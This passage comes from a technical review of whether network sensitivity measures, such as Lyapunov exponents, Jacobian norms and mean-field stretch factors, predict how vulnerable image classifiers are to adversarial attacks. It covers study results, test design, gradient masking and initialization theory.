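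Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found a flaw in that check. The attack software returned the unaltered image whenever it failed to fool the original network. Since that network was fairly robust, most of the supposedly attacked images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the original network as hard as they could on every image and kept the altered version even when it failed to fool that network. Robust accuracy with the added layer fell to 52.2%, against 53.9% for the original network on the same 1,000 images. The difference is too small to show convincingly that the layer does harm, but the reported gain disappeared.

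The same study covered eight other defences that adapt to each input, and all of them were less robust than reported. The robustness of one, which uses control theory to correct a network's internal trajectory, fell from a reported 34.5% to 5.6%.

### Designing a fair test

The neural ODE results show why a weak attack is a poor test of a sensitivity measure. A measure based on stability would have rated the first network as robust, and PGD would have appeared to confirm that rating. If the measure and the attack use the same misleading gradients, they can give the same wrong result.

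A fair test therefore needs an *adaptive* attack, designed with full knowledge of the network and of anything in it that might block gradients. The attack should work on the scores, take many steps from several starting points, and include at least one method that does not use the network's gradients. An input counts as robust only if every attack fails. The test should record the smallest successful perturbation for each image as well as robust accuracy at one budget, because robust accuracy can't rank the networks if the budget is large enough to bring them all down to 0%.

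The test also needs many independently trained networks. If a measure is unrelated to robustness, the rank correlation between them still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ networks. That is 0.5 for five networks and 0.14 for fifty. With thirty networks, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73. Copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights do not provide independent comparisons of architectures or training methods, so estimates of uncertainty based on resampling should resample whole groups of such copies.

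Differences in clean accuracy alone can produce a correlation between sensitivity and robust accuracy. Suppose two networks classify 95% and 80% of clean images correctly, and an attack overturns a tenth of the correct answers in each. Their robust accuracies are 85.5% and 72%, even though their correct answers are equally fragile. A study can control for this by comparing only networks whose clean accuracies are within about a point of each other, or by using only images that all the networks classify correctly.

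The next step is to separate sensitivity from margin and score scale. Taking logarithms of the predicted radius gives

$$\ln r=\ln(\text{margin})-\ln(\text{gradient norm}).$$

One can fit the logarithm of the smallest successful perturbation to the logarithms of the margin and the gradient norm. If the linear estimate holds, their coefficients should be close to +1 and −1, respectively. To test an exponent, one can multiply it by the number of layers to get the logarithm of the largest singular value, and use that in place of the logarithm of the gradient norm. Dividing each network's scores by its median margin before measuring removes the arbitrary scale, so the versions with weights multiplied by 0.9 and 1.1 get identical values.

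Whether the measure is worth computing depends on how it compares with simple baselines, such as the margin alone, ordinary accuracy, the response to random noise and the training method. Training method is especially important when a sample mixes ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Suppose there are 20 of each, and every adversarially trained network is more robust than every ordinary one. A measure that separates the two groups but ranks networks at random within them will have an average rank correlation of 0.75 with robustness. A label for the training method would do just as well, so the correlation should also hold within each group.

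Finally, the measure should work on architectures that weren't used to choose it. The choices of norm, start and end points, and average allow dozens of variants. Among 20 measures unrelated to fragility, tested on 20 networks, the best will typically show a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, by chance. Researchers should settle these choices on one set of architectures, such as residual networks, write down the predicted direction, and then test the measure once on another set, such as vision transformers.

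The test for per-input prediction is slightly different because the scale of the scores does not matter within one network. A few thousand images are enough to estimate the correlation between sensitivity and fragility precisely. The margin still varies from image to image, so it needs the same control. Repeating the test on several networks shows whether the result is specific to one.

### What would count against the hypothesis

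The rescaling example shows that a larger exponent does not always mean a more fragile network. But among networks trained in practice, those with larger exponents may still usually be easier to attack, because training tends to keep margins within a similar range.

A correlation near zero would count against this claim if the sample were large enough. With ten networks it would be weak evidence, but with 200 the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.14 either way, which excludes any strong relationship. The claim would also fail if the correlation disappeared under a stronger attack or changed sign on new architectures. If the correlation disappeared after controlling for margin and ordinary accuracy, the exponent might still work as a rough indicator, but it would not improve predictions based on those two quantities, which are easier to compute.

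For a differentiable network with a nonzero gradient, the margin-to-gradient ratio becomes exact as the distance to the boundary shrinks, so a failure at very short distances would point to a programming error or masked gradients. The ratio may not rank inputs and networks correctly at the larger distances attackers use, where the gradient may have changed, so it should be tested there. If it ranks them no better than the margin alone, measuring the gradient at the input is not worth the effort.

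Testing whether lowering the exponent makes a network more robust requires training pairs of networks that differ only in a penalty on the exponent, then attacking both, because correlations cannot establish causation. If the penalty lowers the exponent but the smallest successful perturbation stays the same, the causal claim is wrong for those networks. This could easily happen, because the final layer can compensate for the penalty, as it did in one of Kuehn and Wöhrer's two-dimensional examples.

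## Results on trained classifiers

Researchers have looked for a link between sensitivity and fragility in two ways. Some measure sensitivity across trained networks, or across inputs to one network, and compare it with attack results or ordinary errors. Others reduce sensitivity during training and then attack the trained network. The training experiments provide better evidence, since networks with small Jacobians near the data withstand gradient-based attacks better. The comparisons are less convincing because the one with the most networks measures sensitivity by running an attack, and the others hardly test attacks.

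### Kent's susceptibility ratio

Kent compares whole networks by the ratio of output change to input change mentioned earlier, and calls it the *susceptibility ratio*. The attack tries to move the output vector as far as possible in five gradient steps, whether or not the network's answer changes. After each step, it returns the image to a fixed distance from the clean photograph. A network's ratio is the geometric mean over many photographs and attack sizes.

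The networks classified photographs of 101 kinds of food from the Food-101 dataset. In ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, perturbations of 32 photographs grew by a factor of about 747 between input and output, which gives an exponent of 0.368 per layer. The growth factor stayed fairly stable when Kent changed the attack size by three orders of magnitude. In five residual networks with 18 to 152 layers, it ranged from 781 to 893.

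Kent measures length per dimension, as mean-field theory does. If the photographs had the common size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, the Euclidean growth in ResNet18 was about 19, compared with 747 for length per dimension, and the Euclidean exponent was 0.165.

Kent also built 24 plain convolutional networks with six depths and four widths, where width is the number of channels (feature maps) per layer. The untrained versions received random noise as input, and the trained ones received photographs. These are the ratios for the narrowest and widest networks:

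| Layers | Untrained, 32 channels | Untrained, 256 channels | Trained, 32 channels | Trained, 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 1.28 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 7.12 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 109 | 92.4 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 96.0 | 48.7 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

As depth increases from 2 to 32 layers, the ratio rises 146-fold in untrained 32-channel networks but only 5.5-fold in trained ones. Width has little consistent effect on the trained networks. Kent does not explain the drop at 64 layers.

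Networks with larger ratios were less accurate under attack, with a correlation of −0.911 between ratio and accuracy at an attack size of 0.01. Kent attacked only photographs that every trained network classified correctly, so differences in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the result. Depth alone does not explain it either. The deep residual networks and the two-layer network all have low ratios, and their accuracy fell at about the same rate under attack.

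The main weakness is that the ratio and the accuracy both come from the same attack, the only one Kent describes. If gradient masking hides a fragile network's worst direction from that attack, the network gets both a low ratio and a high accuracy under attack. The attack is also weak, with only five steps. The stabilized neural ODE described earlier seemed robust against attacks with many more steps until a different attack defeated it completely.

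The effective sample is also smaller than the 24 plain networks that the correlation appears to cover, because width hardly changes the ratio. It is closer to six points, one for each depth. With six independent points, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.99 to −0.38, compared with −0.96 to −0.80 for 24. Among the five residual networks, accuracy under attack was only loosely related to the ratio.

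The correlation does not control for margin, although Kent uses the margin elsewhere, to estimate the largest perturbation that a network can withstand. In Kent's example, a network gives the scores 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. The nearest point on the decision boundary is where the top two scores both equal 1.35. In Kent's norm, the distance to that point is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2+0.75^2}{5}}=0.4743.$$

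Kent prints 0.4703, which must be a mistake, because the next step divides the distance by a ratio of 25 and gets 0.01897, the correct result for 0.4743. Kent warns that the method substantially overestimates the guaranteed radius, because the ratio is an average and a guarantee requires the maximum. The estimated radius would still probably have been a better predictor than the ratio alone, because multiplying all the scores by ten does not change it.

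### Large exponents near decision boundaries

Storm and colleagues computed exponents directly from the Jacobian, so their measure does not depend on an attack. Their first task had 40,000 points in a plane, divided into two classes by a circle. In narrow, deep networks, large exponents formed a ridge along the class boundary, and the direction of greatest stretching ran across it. A very wide network lacks this ridge. Its hidden layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the output layer can separate the classes even if the hidden weights are random.

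Storm and colleagues then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to an accuracy of 98.88%. Images with larger exponents had higher error rates and higher predictive uncertainty. The researchers measured this uncertainty from the averaged predictions of ten networks with different starting weights. In one attack that gradually turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell again beyond it.

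These results suggest that a large exponent marks inputs near a boundary in this narrow network. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the error rates are for clean images and a single attack path cannot establish a correlation. If 98.88% is the accuracy on the 10,000 test images, the error rates are based on only about 112 mistakes. Storm and colleagues, who published the study in *Physical Review Letters* in 2024, also do not compare the exponent with the margin, which is small near a boundary and takes much less computation.

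Whether a ridge appears depends on the training loss and on where the measurement stops. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) proves this for a simple case, with two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction, and a network that has learned the best possible prediction. The decision boundary then lies halfway between the class centres.

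If the network minimizes squared error, its output is steepest at the boundary. If it minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, its score rises at the same rate everywhere, so the exponent is the same at every input. Converting the score into a probability brings the ridge back. The table shows the slopes when the classes are far enough apart to give the cross-entropy score a slope of 2:

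| Distance from boundary | Squared-error output | Cross-entropy score | Cross-entropy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 2 | 0.035 |

The decision boundary is the same in all three columns, so an attacker needs the same perturbation in each. The slope of the cross-entropy score does not indicate which inputs are fragile, but dividing the score by its slope gives the exact distance to the boundary. At a distance of 2, for example, the score is 4 and the ratio is 2. For the squared-error output, the same calculation gives 13.6 because the output becomes much steeper toward the boundary.

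Storm and colleagues trained their two-dimensional networks with squared error, and so did Kuehn and Wöhrer. The ridges in these studies may therefore not appear in the scores of classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

Both studies also measure stretching only up to the last hidden layer, but the output layer can change how inputs rank by fragility. In an example from Panahi and colleagues, the last hidden layer has two units, and the output uses only one of them. Between the boundary and a point at distance 1 from it, the stretching that reaches the output falls from 1 to 0.42, while that in the hidden layer rises from 1.01 to 2.04. The hidden-layer exponent would wrongly rank the more distant point as more fragile.

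With three or more classes, sensitivity can even have a local minimum on a decision boundary. Panahi and colleagues prove that, for three equally spaced Gaussian classes, the sensitivity of the probabilities has such a minimum on the stretches of boundary near the point where all three regions meet. On those stretches, the two leading classes each have a probability between 0.333 and 0.379. A small network they trained on such data showed the predicted pattern.

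Storm and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons from three initial weight variances. One variance kept perturbations the same size on average, another was about 20% higher, and the third was about 20% lower. After training, the exponents were centred near zero in all three cases. If this is common, average exponents will differ little between trained networks, and a high percentile is more likely to reveal differences. But Kent's ratios, which include the output layer, did not settle near 1, and training raised them in every plain network.

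### Exponents of images instead of networks

Some work that mentions both Lyapunov exponents and adversarial examples does not measure a network's sensitivity. Prabhu and colleagues, as described earlier, computed exponents from each image's pixels to detect attacked images.

On MNIST, a detector trained only on clean images caught all 100 images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it also rejected 16.5% of the 200 clean test images. A version of the detector that used four exponents caught every image from DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, but only 4% from the Jacobian Saliency Map Attack, which changes a few influential pixels.

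Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, extended the test to twelve attacks and three datasets. They also applied ordinary image processing, such as adding noise and adjusting contrast, to the clean and attacked images. The detector's average accuracy was 91% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 69% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Equalizing the contrast reduced its accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST from 100% to 57.7%.

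The detector's accuracy closely followed the number of pixels the attack changed, and fell when the attack changed fewer than about half of them. Entropy alone, a simple measure of how evenly an image uses the available grey levels, gave 88% accuracy on MNIST. The exponents therefore probably respond to faint noise spread across the plain background of a digit. Detecting such noise could be useful for filtering inputs, but Pedraza and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

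Pedraza and colleagues assume that deep networks behave as chaotic systems, but their experiments do not test this, because they use the network only as the target for the attacked images. The same three researchers published a follow-up in 2022, *Lyapunov stability for detecting adversarial image examples*. Kuehn and Wöhrer cite it as linking chaos to adversarial vulnerability, although its title also refers to detecting attacked images.

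### Suppressing exponents in neural ODEs

Kuehn and Wöhrer tested their penalty for large exponents on the "two moons" dataset, 4,000 points that form two interlocking crescents in a plane. Each point moves through the plane from time 0 to time 10, and then the final linear layer assigns it to a class. The penalty applied when the largest exponent exceeded 0.05.

One network followed a single fixed rule of motion, and the other followed five rules in succession. In both, penalizing the whole interval changed little because the final layer compensated. Penalizing only the early motion, up to time 2 in the first network and time 6 in the second, widened the zone of low confidence, and both networks still classified the data accurately.

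Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that early suppression improves robustness, but a wider low-confidence zone is not enough to show this. They define this zone as the inputs with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In an ordinary two-class network with a linear score, halving the score would double the zone's width without moving the boundary, so every successful attack would still succeed. A wider zone could help a system that refuses to answer when its confidence is low, which is part of what Kuehn and Wöhrer intend, but it would also make the system refuse more clean inputs.

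The paper includes no attack benchmark on images and leaves image classifiers for future work, so its experiments do not show how much larger a perturbation an attacker would need.

Panahi and colleagues also changed the exponents of a trained network while keeping its decisions nearly the same. They trained a small network on the two-moons dataset, then continued training two copies, one with extra penalties that concentrated hidden-layer stretching near the decision boundary and kept the scores close to their original values. In the copy without the penalties, 19.2% of the test points they assessed had more hidden-layer stretching than the nearest point on the boundary. With the penalties, the share was 0.12%, and accuracy was almost unchanged. A map of hidden-layer exponents can therefore look quite different for two networks that are about equally easy to attack.

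### Penalizing the Jacobian

A penalty on the Jacobian from pixels to scores covers the whole network, so no later layer can compensate for it. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the squared Frobenius norm of this Jacobian to the training loss. They estimate the norm from one random combination of the scores per image. The estimate is too noisy to use for a single image, but the errors largely average out over a batch of 100. Training took about 1.3 times as much computation as usual.

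They compared the penalty with two common methods that were not designed to reduce sensitivity: dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. On MNIST, the results were:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

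The penalty reduced the norm 30-fold at almost the same accuracy, and Hoffman and colleagues report large gains in robustness to both random noise and attacks. Some of the reduction may come from smaller scores, which would not make the network more robust. But the cross-entropy loss limits this because it rises when the margins of correct answers shrink. Training therefore must keep the margins large while reducing the gradients, which raises the margin-to-gradient ratio. This may explain why penalizing the norm can work even though the norm alone is a poor way to compare trained networks.

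The results for weight decay fit this explanation. Weight decay reduced the norm to a seventh of its original value, but in the slices through input space that Hoffman and colleagues plotted, it mainly smoothed the decision boundaries, while the Jacobian penalty moved them further from the data. The slices show only a few directions, so they illustrate this difference but don't measure it.

A recent variant penalizes the largest rate at which any single class score can change with the input. This rate is the length of the longest row of the Jacobian, known as its two-to-infinity norm. Penalizing it is sensible because the gradient of one class's lead over another can be at most twice as long as that row. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) tested this penalty with a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small images in 100 and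 200 classes, respectively.

The penalty improved ordinary accuracy and accuracy under two attacks, the single-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Both attacks use gradients, so the result still needs to be checked for gradient masking.

Pushing the Jacobian all the way to zero would be a mistake. In a ReLU network, the scores near an input $x$ equal $Jx$ plus a constant vector. If $J$ is zero, the whole margin has to come from that constant, and weight decay limits how large it can be. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses this argument to explain why classifiers with zero Jacobians perform worse. Among classifiers with nonzero Jacobians, it identifies the most robust ones by the Jacobian's direction, because size alone does not determine robustness.

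### What adversarial training does to the Jacobian

Adversarial training reduces sensitivity without explicitly penalizing the Jacobian. In *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017), training a small, fully connected network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images altered by the fast gradient sign method strongly reduced the Jacobian's singular values in all directions. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), adversarial training lowered the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm on attacked inputs to 0.143, while penalizing the Jacobian directly lowered it to 0.055.

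Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, explain why this happens. Suppose that the network is exactly linear throughout the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, and that the attacker wants to move the scores as far as possible. With Euclidean lengths, the largest possible movement is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|=\varepsilon\,\sigma_1(J(x)).$$

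Training the network to keep this movement small is the same as penalizing the largest singular value. The equivalence also holds for several other norms, as long as no perturbation within the budget switches a ReLU on or off and the attack takes very large steps before being projected back into the budget. Under these conditions, the attack becomes power iteration. Adversarial training usually uses cross-entropy and budgets large enough to switch some units, so the equivalence is only approximate in practice.

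Roth and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, mainly with a seven-layer convolutional network. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, a penalty on the largest singular value at the training images, and a penalty on the norm of every weight matrix. They set the penalty strengths so that both regularized networks matched the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images.

Adversarial training and the penalty at the training images both reduced the singular values substantially. The two networks were about equally robust, and much more robust than the one with ordinary training. As a control, the penalty on weight matrices barely changed the singular values and gave little protection, so adding a penalty is not enough by itself to produce the gain. A larger residual network gave similar results.

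The weight-matrix penalty probably failed because it controls an upper bound on sensitivity for all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like photographs. Even a good classifier has to change its output sharply somewhere between the classes. A penalty at the training images allows these sharp changes away from the data.

In the experiment, the Jacobian's largest singular value rose quickly in the network with ordinary training as Roth and colleagues moved away from a clean image, but it stayed low in the two robust networks. Checking a few points within the attacker's budget, especially along an attack path, would reveal this difference, which would not show up if the Jacobian were computed only at clean images.

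Sensitivity and attack success are not fully independent here, because the attack follows the same gradients that determine the Jacobian. Attack perturbations lined up closely with the Jacobian's top singular directions, as expected from a procedure that resembles power iteration. The main tests used ten attack steps, although Roth and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with more. They also found that the robust networks were nearly linear throughout the perturbation budget, in both random and attack directions. This makes severe gradient masking less likely, because the gradient at the image remains a good guide to the network's output nearby.

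These results are good evidence that reducing the largest singular value around the data can make a classifier more robust. They are weaker evidence that the singular value can be used to rank arbitrary classifiers by robustness, because the comparison does not separate the fall in sensitivity from changes in the margin. The comparison also covers so few training methods that the same ranking could have been predicted from the training method alone.

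## Whether sensitivity at initialization predicts later fragility

Training a large network is expensive, so it would be useful to predict its fragility from its random starting weights. Mean-field theory describes the sensitivity of an untrained network precisely, and it predicts well which deep networks will train at all. There is little evidence that it also predicts how well the trained network withstands adversarial attacks.

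### The mean-field recursion

The theory treats the starting weights and biases as random numbers. In a layer with $N$ inputs, each weight has mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and each bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. Let $q_\ell$ be the mean square of the numbers that enter the activation function $g$ in layer $\ell$. Each such number in the next layer is a sum of many independent random terms, so in a very wide network it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance

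$$q_{\ell+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[g(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,\zeta)^2\right]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $\zeta$ is a standard Gaussian variable. In networks whose activation function is the S-shaped tanh, Poole and colleagues found that $q_\ell$ often settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers.

Now send a second input through the same network, a tiny distance from the first. If the two differ by $\delta_j$ at unit $j$, their activations differ by $g'(z_j)\,\delta_j$, where $z_j$ is the number entering that unit. The next layer mixes these differences at random and multiplies their mean square by $\sigma_w^2$. The biases cancel because they are the same for both inputs. The squared distance therefore grows in each layer by the stretch factor

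$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[g'(\sqrt{q^*}\,\zeta)^2\right].$$

Nearby inputs converge if $\chi$ is below 1 (the *ordered phase*) and separate if it is above 1 (the *chaotic phase*). The edge of chaos is the set of variances for which $\chi=1$.

The exponent for lengths is $\tfrac12\ln\chi$. For $\chi=1.1$ it is 0.048, so over 50 layers a perturbation's length grows by a factor of $1.1^{25}\approx10.8$ and its squared length by a factor of about 117.

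Papers differ in which rate they report. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) uses the logarithm of the squared distance, which grows at twice the largest Lyapunov exponent. *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian's largest singular value, so its rate for ReLU networks, $\tfrac12\ln(\sigma_w^2/2)$, already includes the factor of one half.

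### How tanh and ReLU networks differ

A ReLU sets half of all Gaussian inputs to zero and leaves the other half unchanged. Both averages in the formulas are then easy to compute:

$$q_{\ell+1}=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\,q_\ell+\sigma_b^2,\qquad \chi=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2.$$

The edge of chaos is at $\sigma_w^2=2$. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026) points out in *Dropout Universality* that this is also the variance used in He initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks.

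With tanh, the edge is a line instead of a single value. It starts at $\sigma_w^2=1$ for a network without biases and reaches $\sigma_w^2=1.76$ when the bias variance is 0.05. Larger weights raise $\chi$ directly, but they also push more units into the flat parts of the tanh curve, which lowers it. With the same bias variance, $\chi$ reaches 1.1 at a weight variance of about 2.3.

The same $\chi$ has different consequences in the two kinds of network:

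| | tanh | ReLU without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Stretch factor $\chi$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Growth of a small perturbation over 50 layers | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Growth of the state itself | none, once settled | 10.8 |
| Growth relative to the state | 10.8 | 1 |

The larger variance does not change any of the ReLU network's decisions, as in the earlier example of rescaled weights. The growth also does not meet this report's definition of chaos, because the states are unbounded.

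In the tanh network, the state stays the same size while the gradient of the scores grows. The decision boundary is roughly ten times closer than in a similar network at the edge of chaos, as long as the linear estimate holds. So $\chi$ can predict the fragility of an untrained tanh network, but not that of a bias-free ReLU network.

Even at the edge of chaos, the states produced by two inputs a finite distance apart slowly become more alike with depth $\ell$. Fernandez Sarmiento shows that one minus the correlation between the two states eventually falls as $1/\ell$ for smooth activation functions such as tanh and as $1/\ell^2$ for ReLU, which has a kink at zero. If this quantity starts at 0.1, then after 50 layers it is still about 0.09 in a tanh network with $q^*=0.14$, but only about 0.008 in a ReLU network. A deep ReLU network therefore maps most inputs to nearly identical states before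 training begins.

### Residual connections

Residual connections carry a perturbation past each block unchanged. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) analyzed how this affects wide, fully connected networks without normalization.

With tanh, each block adds a bounded output, and the mean square of the state grows in proportion to depth. As the units move further into the flat parts of the curve, their average squared slope falls as $1/\sqrt\ell$. The stretch factor of layer $\ell$ is then about $1+c/\sqrt\ell$ for some constant $c$, and the product over $L$ layers is about $e^{2c\sqrt L}$. Quadrupling the depth doubles the logarithm of the total stretch, whereas in a plain chaotic network the logarithm would quadruple.

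That result applies to infinitesimal perturbations. For two inputs a finite distance apart, the squared distance between their states grows only in proportion to depth, and the angle between the states approaches its final value at a polynomial rate. Yang and Schoenholz describe such a network as hovering near the edge of chaos for many layers.

ReLU residual networks still separate inputs exponentially. Each block multiplies squared perturbations by $1+\tfrac12\sigma_v^2\sigma_w^2$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of a second weight matrix at the block's output. In one simulation, this factor was 2.27, and the numbers overflowed after about 100 layers. But the state grows at the same exponential rate, and the angle between two inputs shrinks as in a plain ReLU network. A large Jacobian in a ReLU residual network therefore mostly reflects the growing scale of the state.

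### What the full Jacobian spectrum adds

If all layers have the same width, $\chi^L$ is the mean of the squared singular values of the Jacobian for $L$ layers. Networks with the same mean can have very different largest singular values. For 50 wide linear layers with Gaussian weights and $\sigma_w^2=1$, the mean squared singular value is 1, but the largest singular value is 11.7 by the formula given earlier for random linear networks. Most of the others must therefore be far below 1.

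Orthogonal weight matrices give the same $\chi$, but all 50-layer singular values are exactly 1. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) studied *dynamical isometry*, in which all singular values of the input-output Jacobian are close to 1. A tanh network with orthogonal weights and small activations nearly satisfies this condition, because tanh is almost linear near zero. Each layer of a ReLU network maps about half of the directions to zero, so a ReLU network of constant width cannot satisfy it.

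Dividing by depth hides this difference. Berlyand and colleagues prove that, for very wide ReLU networks, the operator norm and the mean squared singular value give the same edge of chaos as the depth goes to infinity. In the linear example, the exponent falls from 0.049 at 50 layers to 0.007 at 500, while the largest singular value rises from 11.7 to 37. An exponent near zero therefore does not guarantee a small worst-case stretch.

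Their theorem also concerns one fixed input, but an attacker can choose the input. For bias-free ReLU networks, a weight variance below 2 shrinks perturbations around a given input. Berlyand and colleagues need a variance below 1 to show that a deep network shrinks all inputs at once.

### How finite width moves the edge of chaos

Mean-field theory is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a layer of $N$ units, the average that determines the stretch varies from network to network. Researchers disagreed about whether this variation moves the edge of chaos. Expansions of the average over many random networks showed no shift of order $1/N$, but in simulations, including those of Vock and Meisel, the transition occurred at a larger weight variance.

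Caesar's paper (November 2026) explains why both results can be right. In one of its examples, the squared distance starts at 1, and each layer multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays at 1 because a few networks have unusually many factors of 1.1. A typical network has equal numbers of each factor, so its squared distance falls by 1% every two layers and reaches 0.61 after 100 layers.

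The logarithm of the squared distance is therefore a random walk with an average step of

$$\ln\chi+\frac{a_1}{N},$$

where $a_1$ is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the variances. Since $a_1$ is negative, a typical network needs $\chi$ slightly above 1 to preserve distances. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, the edge moves up by about $7.9/N$ in weight variance. That is 0.12 for a width of 64, where simulations gave 0.14. The edge for the average over networks moves the other way.

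This shift does not appear in the expansions because they treat the correction as small at a fixed depth. The effect grows in proportion to $\ell/N$, so it looks like a displaced edge only once the depth $\ell$ is comparable to the width $N$.

The difference is large for narrow, deep networks. In tanh networks 64 units wide, the median squared gradient after backpropagation through 96 layers was 0.08 of its value at the output on the mean-field edge and 0.83 on the corrected edge. At a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32, the same value of $a_1$ would change squared distances by only about 1%.

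### What initialization controls in training

Gradients travel back through the same weights and slopes as perturbations travel forward. In the ordered phase they vanish before reaching the early layers, and in the chaotic phase they explode. Either can prevent a deep network from learning. Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs, without normalization or residual connections. Each accuracy is the mean over 100 networks:

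| Starting weights | $\sigma_w^2$ | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, PyTorch's setting | 1/3 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian, LeCun's rule | 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Gaussian, He's rule | 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| Gaussian, mean-field edge | set by depth | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian, finite-width edge | set by depth and width | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |

A network that always gives the most common digit in the MNIST test set scores 11.4%, so the network with the first setting learned nothing. At 96 layers, networks with orthogonal weights scored 23 percentage points higher than networks with Gaussian weights of the same variance, which shows that the spectrum matters as well as $\chi$. The finite-width correction made no clear difference to accuracy. Caesar attributes most of the improvement over the standard rules to the choice of point on the edge and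 the scaling of the first layer.

Yang and Schoenholz likewise predicted the test accuracy of residual networks on MNIST from their starting variances. With tanh, the largest variance that still gave the best accuracy fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth, as expected if exploding gradients set the limit. With ReLU, the best networks were those with the most growth short of numerical overflow, so choosing the initialization with the smallest gradient growth would not have found them.

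These experiments are strong evidence that initial sensitivity affects accuracy, at least in networks without normalization. None of them attacked the trained networks.

Initialization may also determine whether adversarial training works. In *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023) prove that networks without shortcuts such as residual connections are generally not adversarially trainable, and that greater width reduces the problem. A network will probably be fragile if adversarial training fails, but this result does not show that a larger initial exponent makes an ordinarily trained network easier to attack.

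### How far random networks are from their decision boundaries

An untrained classifier already has decision boundaries, although they mean nothing. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, prove how far an input usually is from the nearest one. For an input $x$ with $n$ values, the Euclidean distance is, with high probability, at least of order

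$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The result holds for very wide ReLU networks with almost any combination of fully connected, convolutional, pooling and residual layers. In a random direction, one can instead travel a fixed fraction of the input's length before reaching a boundary.

The guaranteed distance does not depend on the weight and bias variances. This makes sense for ReLU networks, because changing the weight variance mostly rescales the scores. But it cannot hold in general for deep tanh networks in the chaotic phase, because the gradient grows with depth and the scores do not.

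De Palma and colleagues then trained small residual networks to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, and CIFAR-10 images into two groups of classes. The median distance to an adversarial example was about the same as in random networks of the same architecture on MNIST, but roughly a third as long on CIFAR-10. A forecast from the random networks would have given the right order of magnitude for both datasets but missed the difference between them, which comes from training.

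### Input dimension, an effect that survives training

The factor $\sqrt n$ also appears in Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Take a single linear unit with $d$ inputs and weights of variance $1/d$. A typical weight has an absolute value of about $0.8/\sqrt d$. An attacker who may change every input by $\varepsilon$ matches the sign of each change to that of its weight, and moves the output by

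$$\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|\approx0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

For inputs of variance 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the output moves by 0.44 with 3,072 inputs and by 3.1 with 150,528, the number of values in a 224×224 colour image. The unit's unperturbed output has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move the output by about 0.01, regardless of the number of inputs.

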